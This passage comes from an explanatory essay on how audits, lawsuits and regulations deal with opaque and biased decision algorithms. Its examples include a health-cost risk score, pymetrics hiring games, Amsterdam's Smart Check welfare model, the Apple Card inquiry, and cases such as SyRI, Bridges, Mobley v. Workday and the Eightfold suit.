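Suppose each chronic condition leads to $1,500 of spending for a white patient and $1,000 for a Black patient, and a program accepts everyone with predicted costs of at least $6,000. A white patient qualifies with four conditions, but a Black patient needs six. The model can predict both patients' costs perfectly and still produce this result. With the real tool, too, Black and white patients with the same score went on to have very similar costs. An auditor who only compared its predictions with actual costs would have called it unbiased.

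An explanation of the model would probably not have helped much either. The tool used detailed records of the previous year's care, such as visits to cardiologists and the number of X-rays. A feature attribution might have shown that these raised a patient's score, which looks sensible in a tool for finding people who need care. The fault was in what the model was trained to predict, which anyone could have learned from a plain description of the product.

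Knowing that the target was cost raised the question of bias but couldn't answer it, because sicker patients do tend to cost more. According to Chicago Booth, the researchers thought cost was a reasonable choice on some level. They needed the diagnoses and test results to show that cost was a worse measure of need for Black patients than for white patients. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) use the case in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* to argue that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it begins after an institution has chosen its objective. They want auditors to record who chose the objective and which alternatives those people considered.

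The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients. Retraining the tool to predict a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%, according to HealthExec. This repair required someone able to retrain the tool, but it did not require a model that people could understand.

A hospital may be able to check a target before anyone builds a model to predict it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method for comparing three possible targets: total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. The method needed only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, to identify the target that would produce the least bias. The choice of inputs may matter too. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the same case to examine how that choice affects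 which patients a tool identifies. Inspecting the model could help more with inputs than with targets, because it would show which inputs the tool relied on.

### Hiring tests that passed on average

Pymetrics screened job applicants with online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and planning ability. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in pymetrics' database. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and in the standard version pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. Positions attracted about 2,400 applications on average, so recruiters were unlikely to look at anyone pymetrics had not recommended.

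For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants could not see the model or anyone else's results. The researchers' agreement with pymetrics let the company review drafts for 30 days and remove confidential information, but not veto the findings.

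Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. The company's researchers had earlier published a similar analysis and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US employment law.

Bommasani and colleagues object that the US guidelines apply the test to each job separately. They had enough data to run the test for Black applicants at 772 positions. At 82 of these (10.6%), the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Those 82 positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of the positions tested showed adverse impact, and those positions received 14.7% of their applications.

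#### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose a vendor screens for two jobs, and each attracts 100 Black and 100 white applicants.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

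The pooled figures are equal, but both jobs fail the test. The finance job fails it for Black applicants, and the warehouse job fails it for white applicants, whose ratio is 50/70, or about 0.71. A Black applicant who wants to work in finance gains nothing from the warehouse's preference for other Black applicants.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains the result with an example in which opposite patterns cancel out. In the pymetrics data, however, only four of 877 positions showed adverse impact on white applicants, so pooling seems to have hidden adverse impact mostly by diluting it. If a tool recommended half of each group for nine jobs, but 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants for a tenth job of the same size, the pooled rates would be 48% and 50%. The ratio between them would be 0.96, which would hide the disparity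 in the tenth job.

The count also depends on how strictly researchers guard against chance findings. Bommasani and colleagues used a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms below 5%. Without it, 136 positions (17.6%) showed adverse impact on Black applicants. They note that the uncorrected figure may matter to a regulator who investigates one employer at a time.

If pymetrics had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the affected positions as often as the most recommended group, about 40,000 more of their applications would have gone forward. The 26% figure is a share of applications, although Stanford HAI describes it as a share of Black applicants. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one affected position was higher, at 30.7%.

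#### An earlier audit of seven models

Outsiders had inspected pymetrics's models before, in an audit that the company funded. Wilson and colleagues (2021) examined seven models and, as Bommasani and colleagues report, found that pymetrics constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Two of the audit's eight authors, Lewis Baker and Frida Polli, also co-wrote the company's own analysis.

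The two findings are compatible. Seven models are a small sample, and a developer can equalise selection rates among the people it uses for training without equalising them among the people who later apply. Wilson and colleagues could examine how pymetrics built a model, but finding out whether the precautions had worked required counting the recommendations for actual applicants.

Explanations of the models probably would not have revealed the disparity. They might have shown that a finance model favoured quick and cautious players, but that description contains no reference to race. The audit of outcomes did not identify the cause of the disparity. The current employees a model was trained to recognise may have been mostly white, or the games may have measured something that differed between groups for another reason. Bommasani and colleagues did not see how pymetrics developed its models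 and could not tell whether a less discriminatory alternative would have served employers equally well. They also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so the adverse impact they found does not establish that any employer broke the law.

About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. More than half of the positions had too little data to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they undercounted the affected positions and people. The percentages are less certain, because applicants who report their race may differ from those who don't.

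The agreement gave pymetrics the right to start fixing any problems before publication and to have the paper describe those efforts. The paper describes no such efforts and includes no reply from the company.

#### The same people, rejected repeatedly

The records also showed that different employers sometimes gave an applicant the same test, which no single employer could have noticed. Forty-two models screened for more than one company, and an applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations. If each position had independently turned away 42% of applicants, roughly the average, only about 3% would have received none.

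Bommasani and colleagues also asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, which would be impossible with human recruiters, and got usable results for 939. Each of the 939 would have been recommended by at least 52 models. The people who failed everywhere they applied had therefore failed only the tests they happened to take, not every test the company had. This harms individuals and could occur even if every racial group had the same selection rate. An applicant who didn't know that one vendor's models had led to several rejections would have had no reason to suspect it.

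### An explainable model in Amsterdam

The city of Amsterdam tried to avoid both opacity and bias from the start. It developed Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for further investigation. Investigators could ask a flagged applicant for bank statements, call her to meetings or visit her home. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find faulty applications among a larger share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

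Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says that journalists asked the city for the code, data and documents for the algorithm, Smart Check, in January 2023, and that to their surprise the city complied immediately. According to the Pulitzer Center, Lighthouse Reports and its partners, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, received several versions of the model. They had access to nearly everything about Smart Check except the applicants' individual records, which the city could not share under European data protection law.

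The city had chosen an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so a person can see how each one affects the score. Its 15 inputs included information about an applicant's address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits, according to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the city's Algorithm Register. The model did not use sex, nationality or ethnic background as inputs, but the designers knew that some of the inputs it did use could act as proxies for them. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator.

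The city also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project, Lighthouse Reports says.

#### What the first tests found

The model could inherit prejudice from past investigations, because caseworkers had labelled applications partly by subjective judgement. They had also labelled more than half of the applications in the training data as worth investigating, although they flagged only about 7% of applicants in practice.

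Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last shows that a flag was more often wrong for Dutch applicants. The two sides in the COMPAS dispute could likewise each cite a measure in their favour. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

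It then tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

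#### The correction and the pilot

To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. Among the rest, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between a non-Western background and a faulty application in the data used to retrain the model.

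On past applications, the correction worked. The city then used the new model on live applications in the summer of 2023.

| Who or what selected the applications | Groups more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women; people with only Dutch nationality |
| Original model, past applications | Non-Dutch citizens, by 30%; people with non-Western nationalities, almost twice as often |
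| Corrected model, past applications | Almost no difference between Western and non-Western nationalities |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch citizens; women, by 22% |

The bias had reappeared in the opposite direction. The model also led to more investigations but was not much better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications. In November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project.

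The correction had side effects even before the pilot. Among people who had done nothing wrong, full-time parents were already more likely to be flagged than others, and the correction widened that gap. It also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. A developer who corrects for one group and one measure also has to check the others.

The city found the first of these biases by counting wrong flags in each group, not by following how the model worked, and the same kind of count in the pilot revealed the second. A chart of how income or housing affected the score would have explained an individual flag but not the size of the disparity, which also depended on who applied and how investigators judged them.

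Although this is the most open of the four systems, it is still unclear why its bias reversed. The journalists suggest that the threshold for a flag was too low, which would account for the many needless investigations but not for the change in which groups faced them. The pilot lasted only a few months, so chance may have played a part.

The journalists' figures also have weaknesses. The journalists designed the tests, but the city ran them on the real data and returned totals, so the figures depend on the city's numbers being accurate. The journalists saw no sign of manipulation, and the totals largely matched the city's internal reports. But the city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases, and its later results for the corrected model differed slightly from those it had published.

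Public documentation can also go out of date. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use. It still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and it refers to the pilot only as in progress. A reader relying on the entry would learn what data the model used but get the wrong impression of its fairness.

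### The Apple Card inquiry

Suspicion of the Apple Card began in November 2019, when the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. According to Banking Dive, he said that Apple and Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, were delegating credit decisions to a "black box". In *About the Apple Card*, his wife, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019), wrote that representatives told her "It's just the algorithm" and gave her no way to make her case. After her husband's complaint attracted attention, a manager raised her limit to match his but still gave no real explanation.

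Other couples reported similar differences. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said that his limit was ten times his wife's, though they had no separate accounts or assets. But a reporter for Fortune (2019) got a limit of $20,000 while her husband got $7,500, though their credit scores were almost identical. A few cases cannot establish a pattern in either direction, particularly when people are more likely to publicise a result that seems unjust.

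Because the system was opaque, people guessed at the cause. MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019) said the algorithm had probably learned to give women less credit because lenders had done so in the past. The suspicion was reasonable, but nobody outside the companies had the records to test it at the time.

The New York State Department of Financial Services opened an investigation within days. Its superintendent, Linda Lacewell, rejected Goldman Sachs's defence that an algorithm scored each person's creditworthiness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Apple gets in trouble over the ‘sexism’ of its new Apple Card* (2019). Investigators reviewed thousands of pages of records, interviewed applicants and witnesses, and analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. They looked for disparate treatment and disparate impact, as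 FindKnowDo's *NYDFS Vindicates Apple Card in Investigation on Discrimination Claims* explains.

In March 2021 the department reported no unlawful discrimination. Women and men with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes, and the investigators found no evidence that the bank deliberately judged them by different standards. The department criticised poor customer service and a perceived lack of transparency, which had undermined trust in the decisions. According to Banking Dive, it also called the decisions "explainable". The system was therefore opaque to customers mainly because nobody told them the reasons, which could have been given.

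Lacewell suggested that one source of the confusion was that authorised users of a spouse's account may wrongly believe they have the same credit profile as the spouse. An explanation could have cleared up such a case quickly, but only a comparison of large numbers of applicants could show whether the bank treated women fairly in general.

#### What the finding leaves open

Comparing people with similar credit characteristics leaves out any inequality in the characteristics themselves. Suppose a bank gives a limit of $10,000 to everyone with a long credit history and $2,000 to everyone else. If 60% of men and 40% of women have long histories, the average limit is $6,800 for men and $5,200 for women. The bank would pass the comparison, because women and men with the same history get the same limit.

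Whether this is unfair depends on why the histories differ. If women have shorter histories because lenders or husbands kept accounts out of their names, the rule passes on an earlier disadvantage, even though a short history may be a good reason for caution. According to Goodwin's *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021), the department concluded that the data lenders use to develop models "can perpetuate unintended biased outcomes", even without unlawful discrimination. The 2019 suspicion was wrong if it meant that the bank treated women worse than comparable men, but the inquiry did not rule out that past inequality affected which applicants counted as comparable.

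The analysis also covered only one lender in one state. It tested for differences by sex, and finding no bias against women does not show whether there was bias by race or disability.

In response to the inquiry, Apple and Goldman Sachs tried to improve transparency and help rejected applicants build their credit. They also dropped a policy that made approved customers wait six months before appealing their terms. So the department found an opacity problem worth fixing in a system where it had found no unlawful bias.

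### Which kind of access mattered

These audits used several kinds of information. Code and trained models show how a system calculates its outputs. Development documents describe what the system was meant to predict and the data it was trained on. Records of decisions show whom it selected. Outcome data show what later turned out to be true, such as how ill a patient was or whether an application was faulty.

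| | Health program | Pymetrics | Smart Check | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most useful access | The target, with records of illness | Decisions for each job, with race | Rechecked applications, with nationality and sex | Applicants' credit data and decisions, with sex |
| Finding | Black patients were sicker at the same score | Adverse impact at some positions | Bias that changed direction after a correction | No unlawful discrimination |
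| Cause | Cost stood in for illness | Unknown | Unknown for the pilot | No unlawful bias to trace |
| Would explaining the model have shown it? | Probably not, unless the explanation named the target | Probably not | No, although the model was explainable | It could explain one limit, but not clear the bank |

All four cases required records of decisions. The Amsterdam journalists had the code and documentation but concluded that they could not check the city's claims without test data. Access to the code was more useful for establishing what the city had tried to do, including which groups it had and had not tried to correct for.

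Auditors sometimes needed more than a system's decisions. A table of who entered the health program would have made it look generous to Black patients, and only the medical records showed otherwise. Bommasani and colleagues had no comparable data on job performance, so they could find adverse impact but could not say whether the tests were justified.

The health case is the only one in which auditors found a disparity and convincingly explained its cause. They did so by comparing the algorithm's documented target with patients' illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that outsiders without an algorithm's training data, objective and prediction method can only guess at mechanisms. This supports demands for more openness, though mainly about the choices developers made. A full account of the model's internal calculations would have added little to the auditors' explanation.

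Nobody in these four cases discovered the bias, or its absence, by following how the model worked. But four cases can't show that code never matters. If a programmer wrote a rule that penalised women directly, reading the code would expose it at once. Code could also help to establish that the model a company submitted for an audit was the same one it used on the public.

Access depended heavily on who was willing or able to provide it. Pymetrics shared its records voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from doing the same. They suggest legislators consider requiring access for researchers. Amsterdam released its material to journalists at once, but the same journalists had earlier spent two years pursuing the training data, model file and code of Rotterdam's welfare system, according to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on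 what we did and how we did it*. Rotterdam told them it had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. If only the more careful organisations open their systems, published audits may make AI systems in general look fairer than they are.

Regulators can compel access, but they also need a legal reason to examine outcomes. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to stop using disparate impact to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Risks Defanging Fair Lending Enforcement as AI Use Grows* (2025) noted that statistics on lending outcomes may be the only way to find some bias, because lenders guard their algorithms as trade secrets. The bureau has since adopted a final rule revising the regulation. Ballard Spahr's *NYDFS Says Disparate Impact Remains In Effect* (2026) reports that New York's financial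 regulator responded that disparate impact remains in effect. The regulator can therefore still make the kind of comparison it used to clear the Apple Card.

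## Court cases and rules

Someone who suspects discrimination often has to sue before seeing any of a company's records. If she can't show how the system works because she has no access to it, judges must decide how that affects her case. Some judges have treated opacity as a reason to demand proof of fairness. Other cases concern only opacity or only bias, because the claimants relied on a law that covers just one of them.

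### How secrecy shifted the burden of proof

The earliest of these cases did not involve AI. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid everyone in a pay grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for factors such as flexibility, training and length of service. A trade union compared the pay of 157 workers and found that men earned 6.85% more than women on average. According to ICLR's summary of the case, *Handels-og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1991), only the employer knew the criteria for the supplements.

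The judgment, the European Court of Justice's *Handels- og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark y Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening* (1989), follows roughly these steps:

1. A woman at Danfoss could not tell why a man doing the same work earned more, because she didn't know how the company had applied its criteria to either of them.
2. The most she could establish was a difference in average pay.
3. If she also had to prove the cause of that difference, she would have no effective way to enforce her right to equal pay.
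4. Once she shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must therefore prove that its pay practice is not discriminatory.
5. To do so, the employer has to explain how it applied the criteria, which makes the system transparent.

The court did not treat secrecy as a form of discrimination. If men and women had earned the same on average, the secret pay supplements would not have shifted the burden of proof to the employer.

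The explanation mattered because some criteria were more suspect than others. The court thought that a supplement for good work should not systematically disadvantage women, so if it did, the employer must have misapplied it. A supplement for working variable hours could disadvantage women with family responsibilities, and the employer would have to show that flexibility was important for the job. Length of service needed no special justification, although the European Court of Justice (2006) later required one if a worker raises serious doubts about whether longer service improves job performance.

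Galina Meister, a software developer, applied twice to a German company, which rejected her without an interview and would not say whether it had hired someone else. In 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she had no right to this information. But it added that a national court could count a company's refusal to disclose any information among the facts that suggest discrimination.

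The EU went further on pay in its 2023 Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to implement by June 2026. An employer that has not met its disclosure duties must prove that it did not discriminate, even if the worker has not first shown a gap in average pay. This rule does not apply if the breach was minor and clearly unintentional.

The Danfoss rule is harder to use against a hiring program. The union could collect pay figures from people who worked in the same place, but rejected applicants don't know one another, and each knows only her own result.

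### Public bodies that could not vouch for their tools

The Dutch government's SyRI system linked records from tax, benefits and other agencies to pick out people who might be committing fraud. In February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the law behind it violated the right to respect for private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020).

The judges accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim, but the government had to show that the intrusion was proportionate. It had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour to avoid detection, and had not given the court the information needed to check its description of the system. It had also used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The judges saw a risk that a system combining so much data would unintentionally make connections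 based on low income or an immigrant background. Officials reviewed the results for mistakes, but the court did not consider this enough. Because it could not examine the indicators and the model, it could not tell whether the government had dealt with the risk.

The claimants in the SyRI case won without figures on how the system had treated different groups. The government had to justify an intrusion into private life, so the lack of evidence counted against it. A private company would not usually have to justify itself in this way unless someone had shown that it was discriminating.

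The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated, although Privacy First, one of the claimants, says the system had discriminatory and stigmatising effects. The government did not appeal, so the ruling is final.

English judges reached a similar result in August 2020 through equality law. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had challenged South Wales Police's use of face recognition software to compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. British public authorities must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. A lower court had found no breach of this duty because the police had no particular reason to suspect that the software was biased.

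The Court of Appeal disagreed. It reasoned that the duty exists to make authorities look for discrimination they might otherwise overlook, so the police could not wait for evidence of bias before making enquiries. Because the duty concerned process, Bridges did not have to prove the software was biased. The police argued that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it, but the judges pointed out that people make mistakes too.

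The police also offered an officer's review of 290 alerts, which found that 66% of those for men and 82% of those for women were false. These percentages don't show how often the software wrongly flagged passers-by of each sex, because calculating that requires the number of men and women it scanned. The police had deleted the images of everyone who did not match, which protected people's privacy but made the comparison impossible.

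An expert for Bridges said he would need details of the training data to assess the software. The vendor said its data covered both sexes and many ethnic groups, but kept the details confidential for commercial reasons. The court found the confidentiality understandable, but held that the police could not rely on it because they could not delegate their duty to a vendor. The police had never satisfied themselves, directly or through independent testing, that the software had no unacceptable bias.

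In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the same vendor's software for South Wales Police and the Metropolitan Police without needing the vendor's training data. It measured the software's errors on people whose identities were known. At the match threshold the forces were using, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference in errors between ethnic groups. At lower thresholds, the software wrongly matched black people more often. The police choose the threshold, so knowing how the vendor had trained the model would not have shown whether the software was biased in use.

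American judges have been more tolerant of secret tools. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence of Eric Loomis, who had challenged the use of his COMPAS score. The court required future reports containing such scores to warn judges that the method is a trade secret and that some studies have raised concerns about how it treats minority defendants. It addressed both opacity and possible bias through these warnings, and did not require the state to show that the tool was fair.

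### Two lawsuits over hiring software

Two current American lawsuits separate the problems almost completely. The older is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in 2023 against Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applicants. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and was rejected every time, according to Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*. One rejection email arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Mobley had no explanation from Workday, but Judge Rita Lin treated the timing as support for his claim that software had made the decision, which helped him get past the first stage of the case.

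In 2024 Lin dismissed his claim that Workday discriminated intentionally, but let him proceed on disparate impact. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she held Workday was not an employment agency. As a vendor, it could still be liable as an "agent" of the employers, because they had plausibly delegated to it their usual task of rejecting or advancing candidates. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide.

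Workday has since tried to narrow the case. Law360 reported in March 2026 that the disparate impact claims would proceed, while the plaintiffs had to amend some of their disability and California claims. They did so, and Lin ruled on the new version on 22 June. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, set out what she decided:

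- California's discrimination law can apply to applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters.
- One plaintiff can argue that the software identifies illness through proxies, such as medical leave.
- A claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants fails, because the plaintiffs added it without permission.

Workday denies the allegations. Its spokesperson said that the software "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). That doesn't answer the claim about proxies, because a gap in someone's employment history may look like information about qualifications and still indicate an illness.

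No court has yet found that the tools discriminate. Workday filed its opposition to a full class action on 10 November 2026, and the hearing is scheduled for 9 March 2027. The plaintiffs' main difficulty may be getting the records they need to prove disparate impact, not the complexity of the model. Strydom reports that the court refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because the data belong to the employers, who keep them in separate accounts. The court also held that Workday is responsible for what its own AI does, but not for screening on criteria that an employer chose. The plaintiffs may therefore have to show whether Workday's AI or an employer's criteria produced a disparity, which is harder than showing that a disparity exists.

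The other lawsuit is about secrecy. Kistler and Bhaumik (2026), in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, allege that the hiring-software company Eightfold secretly scores applicants from 0 to 5 on how likely they are to succeed in a job. Erin Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for jobs at PayPal. Sruti Bhaumik applied to Microsoft and received an automated rejection two days later. They say Eightfold built profiles of them partly from outside sources and never gave them a chance to see or correct the results.

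Kistler and Bhaumik do not allege discrimination. They rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a federal law about companies that compile reports on people for lenders, insurers and employers. If the law applies, an employer must tell the applicant about the report, get her permission, and show her the report before rejecting her because of it, so that she can dispute mistakes. The company that compiles the report must make the employer certify that it follows these rules. Kistler and Bhaumik say that Eightfold did not require this certification. They also rely on a similar California law and on the state's law against unfair competition.

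| | Workday | Eightfold |
|---|---|---|
| Main allegation | The software disproportionately rejects applicants who are Black, female, disabled or over 40 | The company scores applicants without letting them see or correct the result |
| Type of law | Employment discrimination | Consumer reporting |
| Must the plaintiffs prove bias? | Yes | No |
| Must they prove that the system was hidden from them? | No | They must prove that Eightfold left out required steps, most of which concern disclosure |
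| Position in early December 2026 | Class hearing set for March 2027 | No reported ruling on Eightfold's motion to dismiss |

Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that the case has moved from a California state court to a federal one. Eightfold asked the court in April to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it sells software, does not compile dossiers from outside sources and is not a consumer reporting agency. The plaintiffs cite 2024 guidance in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) suggested that companies like Eightfold could be covered, but the bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, so the court will have to interpret the Act without it.

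The plaintiffs quote a post by an Eightfold engineer that describes "interpretable features" and "explainable inference of match scores". If that description of the system is accurate, Eightfold may be able to explain its scores even if applicants can't see them.

Winning either case would not necessarily solve the problem raised in the other. If Kistler and Bhaumik win, applicants might be able to correct a wrong job title in their profiles, but the average score could still be lower for one racial group. If Mobley wins, Workday might have to make its selection rates more equal, but applicants might still never learn how it rated them. The cases overlap because disclosed scores would give applicants evidence for a discrimination claim. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires employers to certify that they won't use a report to violate equal opportunity law.

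### Duties to explain

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they must give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, so a lender with a complex model needs a way to work out which inputs counted most.

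Congress deliberately put this duty in a law against discrimination. A Senate committee argued in a 1976 report that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they knew they had to explain themselves, and that the reasons would also help applicants improve their credit or correct errors. Helping applicants seems the more realistic aim. A woman who learns that her credit history is too short can check whether the lender has the right dates, but she can't tell from the notice whether men with equally short histories got loans or whether the rule excludes women more often.

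European law treats explanations mainly as part of data protection. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet ran an automated credit check on her. EU law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her data.

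The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand how it used her data and to challenge the decision. Telling her how different data about her would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law could not exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule.

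This judgment gives limited help to someone looking for bias. An applicant might learn that a different address would have got her a loan, but the lender could choose to mention her income instead. The ruling does not entitle her to know how other applicants fared, although a judge who sees the company's method may notice something she would not.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a broader right to an explanation. It covers significant decisions that an organisation makes using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit and welfare, even if a person makes the final decision. The person affected can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

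### Duties to check for bias

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, allows an employer to screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has checked the tool within the past year. The auditor calculates the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Hispanic women. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

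The auditor can do this without seeing the model, so the audit can test for bias in a closed system. The law still has several gaps. An audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, both of which are at issue in the Workday case. The law sets no failing ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though a rejected candidate could cite the figure in a lawsuit. Employers can also rely on data pooled from several companies in some circumstances, which can hide a disparity at one employer, as the pymetrics records showed.

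The city also did little to enforce the law at first. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, and that since January 2026 the city has issued its first fines, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them before anyone uses the system. This could catch skewed records that an audit of outcomes would reveal only after people had lost jobs or loans. But checking the data doesn't guarantee fair results, as Amsterdam found when bias reappeared in its pilot.

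The AI Act also lets authorities that protect fundamental rights combine the two approaches. Under Article 77, they can demand the documentation for a high-risk system and, if that isn't enough to tell whether someone has broken the law, ask for a technical test.

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has delayed much of this. Article 10 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The timing of Article 86 is less clear. It is not one of the technical duties on developers, but it covers only systems that count as high-risk, so people may find it hard to use before the postponed rules apply.

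| Rule | What the organisation must provide | Who receives it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit-denial notice | Main reasons for a refusal | The applicant | A gap between groups |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling | The procedure and principles behind an automated decision | The person affected; a court or regulator may see more | A gap between groups |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of a decision | The person affected | A gap between groups |
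| New York City's hiring audit | Impact ratios by sex and race | The public | The cause, and bias by age or disability |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Examination of data for bias, and steps to reduce it | Mainly regulators, through documentation | Bias that appears only in use |

The US federal government has been cutting back its checks on outcomes. An executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate impact a low priority. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion against the employment guidelines. Mills reports that the attorneys general of 14 states replied on 17 September that disparate impact liability remains valid under state and federal law. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so an agency cannot abolish it, and private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue.

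In credit, the CFPB has also moved away from disparate impact, but lenders must still give reasons for refusals. Colorado similarly replaced its 2024 AI law, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law imposes narrower duties of notice and disclosure from 1 January 2027, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). Lawmakers can evidently keep a duty to inform people while dropping a duty to prevent bias. People may then receive more explanations without anyone having to compare how groups fare.

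### Why lawsuits don't reveal how common the problems are

The number of court cases is a poor measure of how often AI systems are opaque or biased. Claims Journal cites surveys in which more than 80% of US employers used AI tools in hiring, yet there has been little litigation. Experts suggest that many applicants don't know an employer used AI, and that such cases are complicated to bring.

Opacity can affect which bias cases reach court, as well as how many. Suppose 100 biased systems are open to inspection and another 100 are closed, and people sue over ten of the open systems but only one of the closed ones. Someone who read only the judgments might conclude that bias is mostly a problem of open systems, even though just as many of the closed systems are biased.

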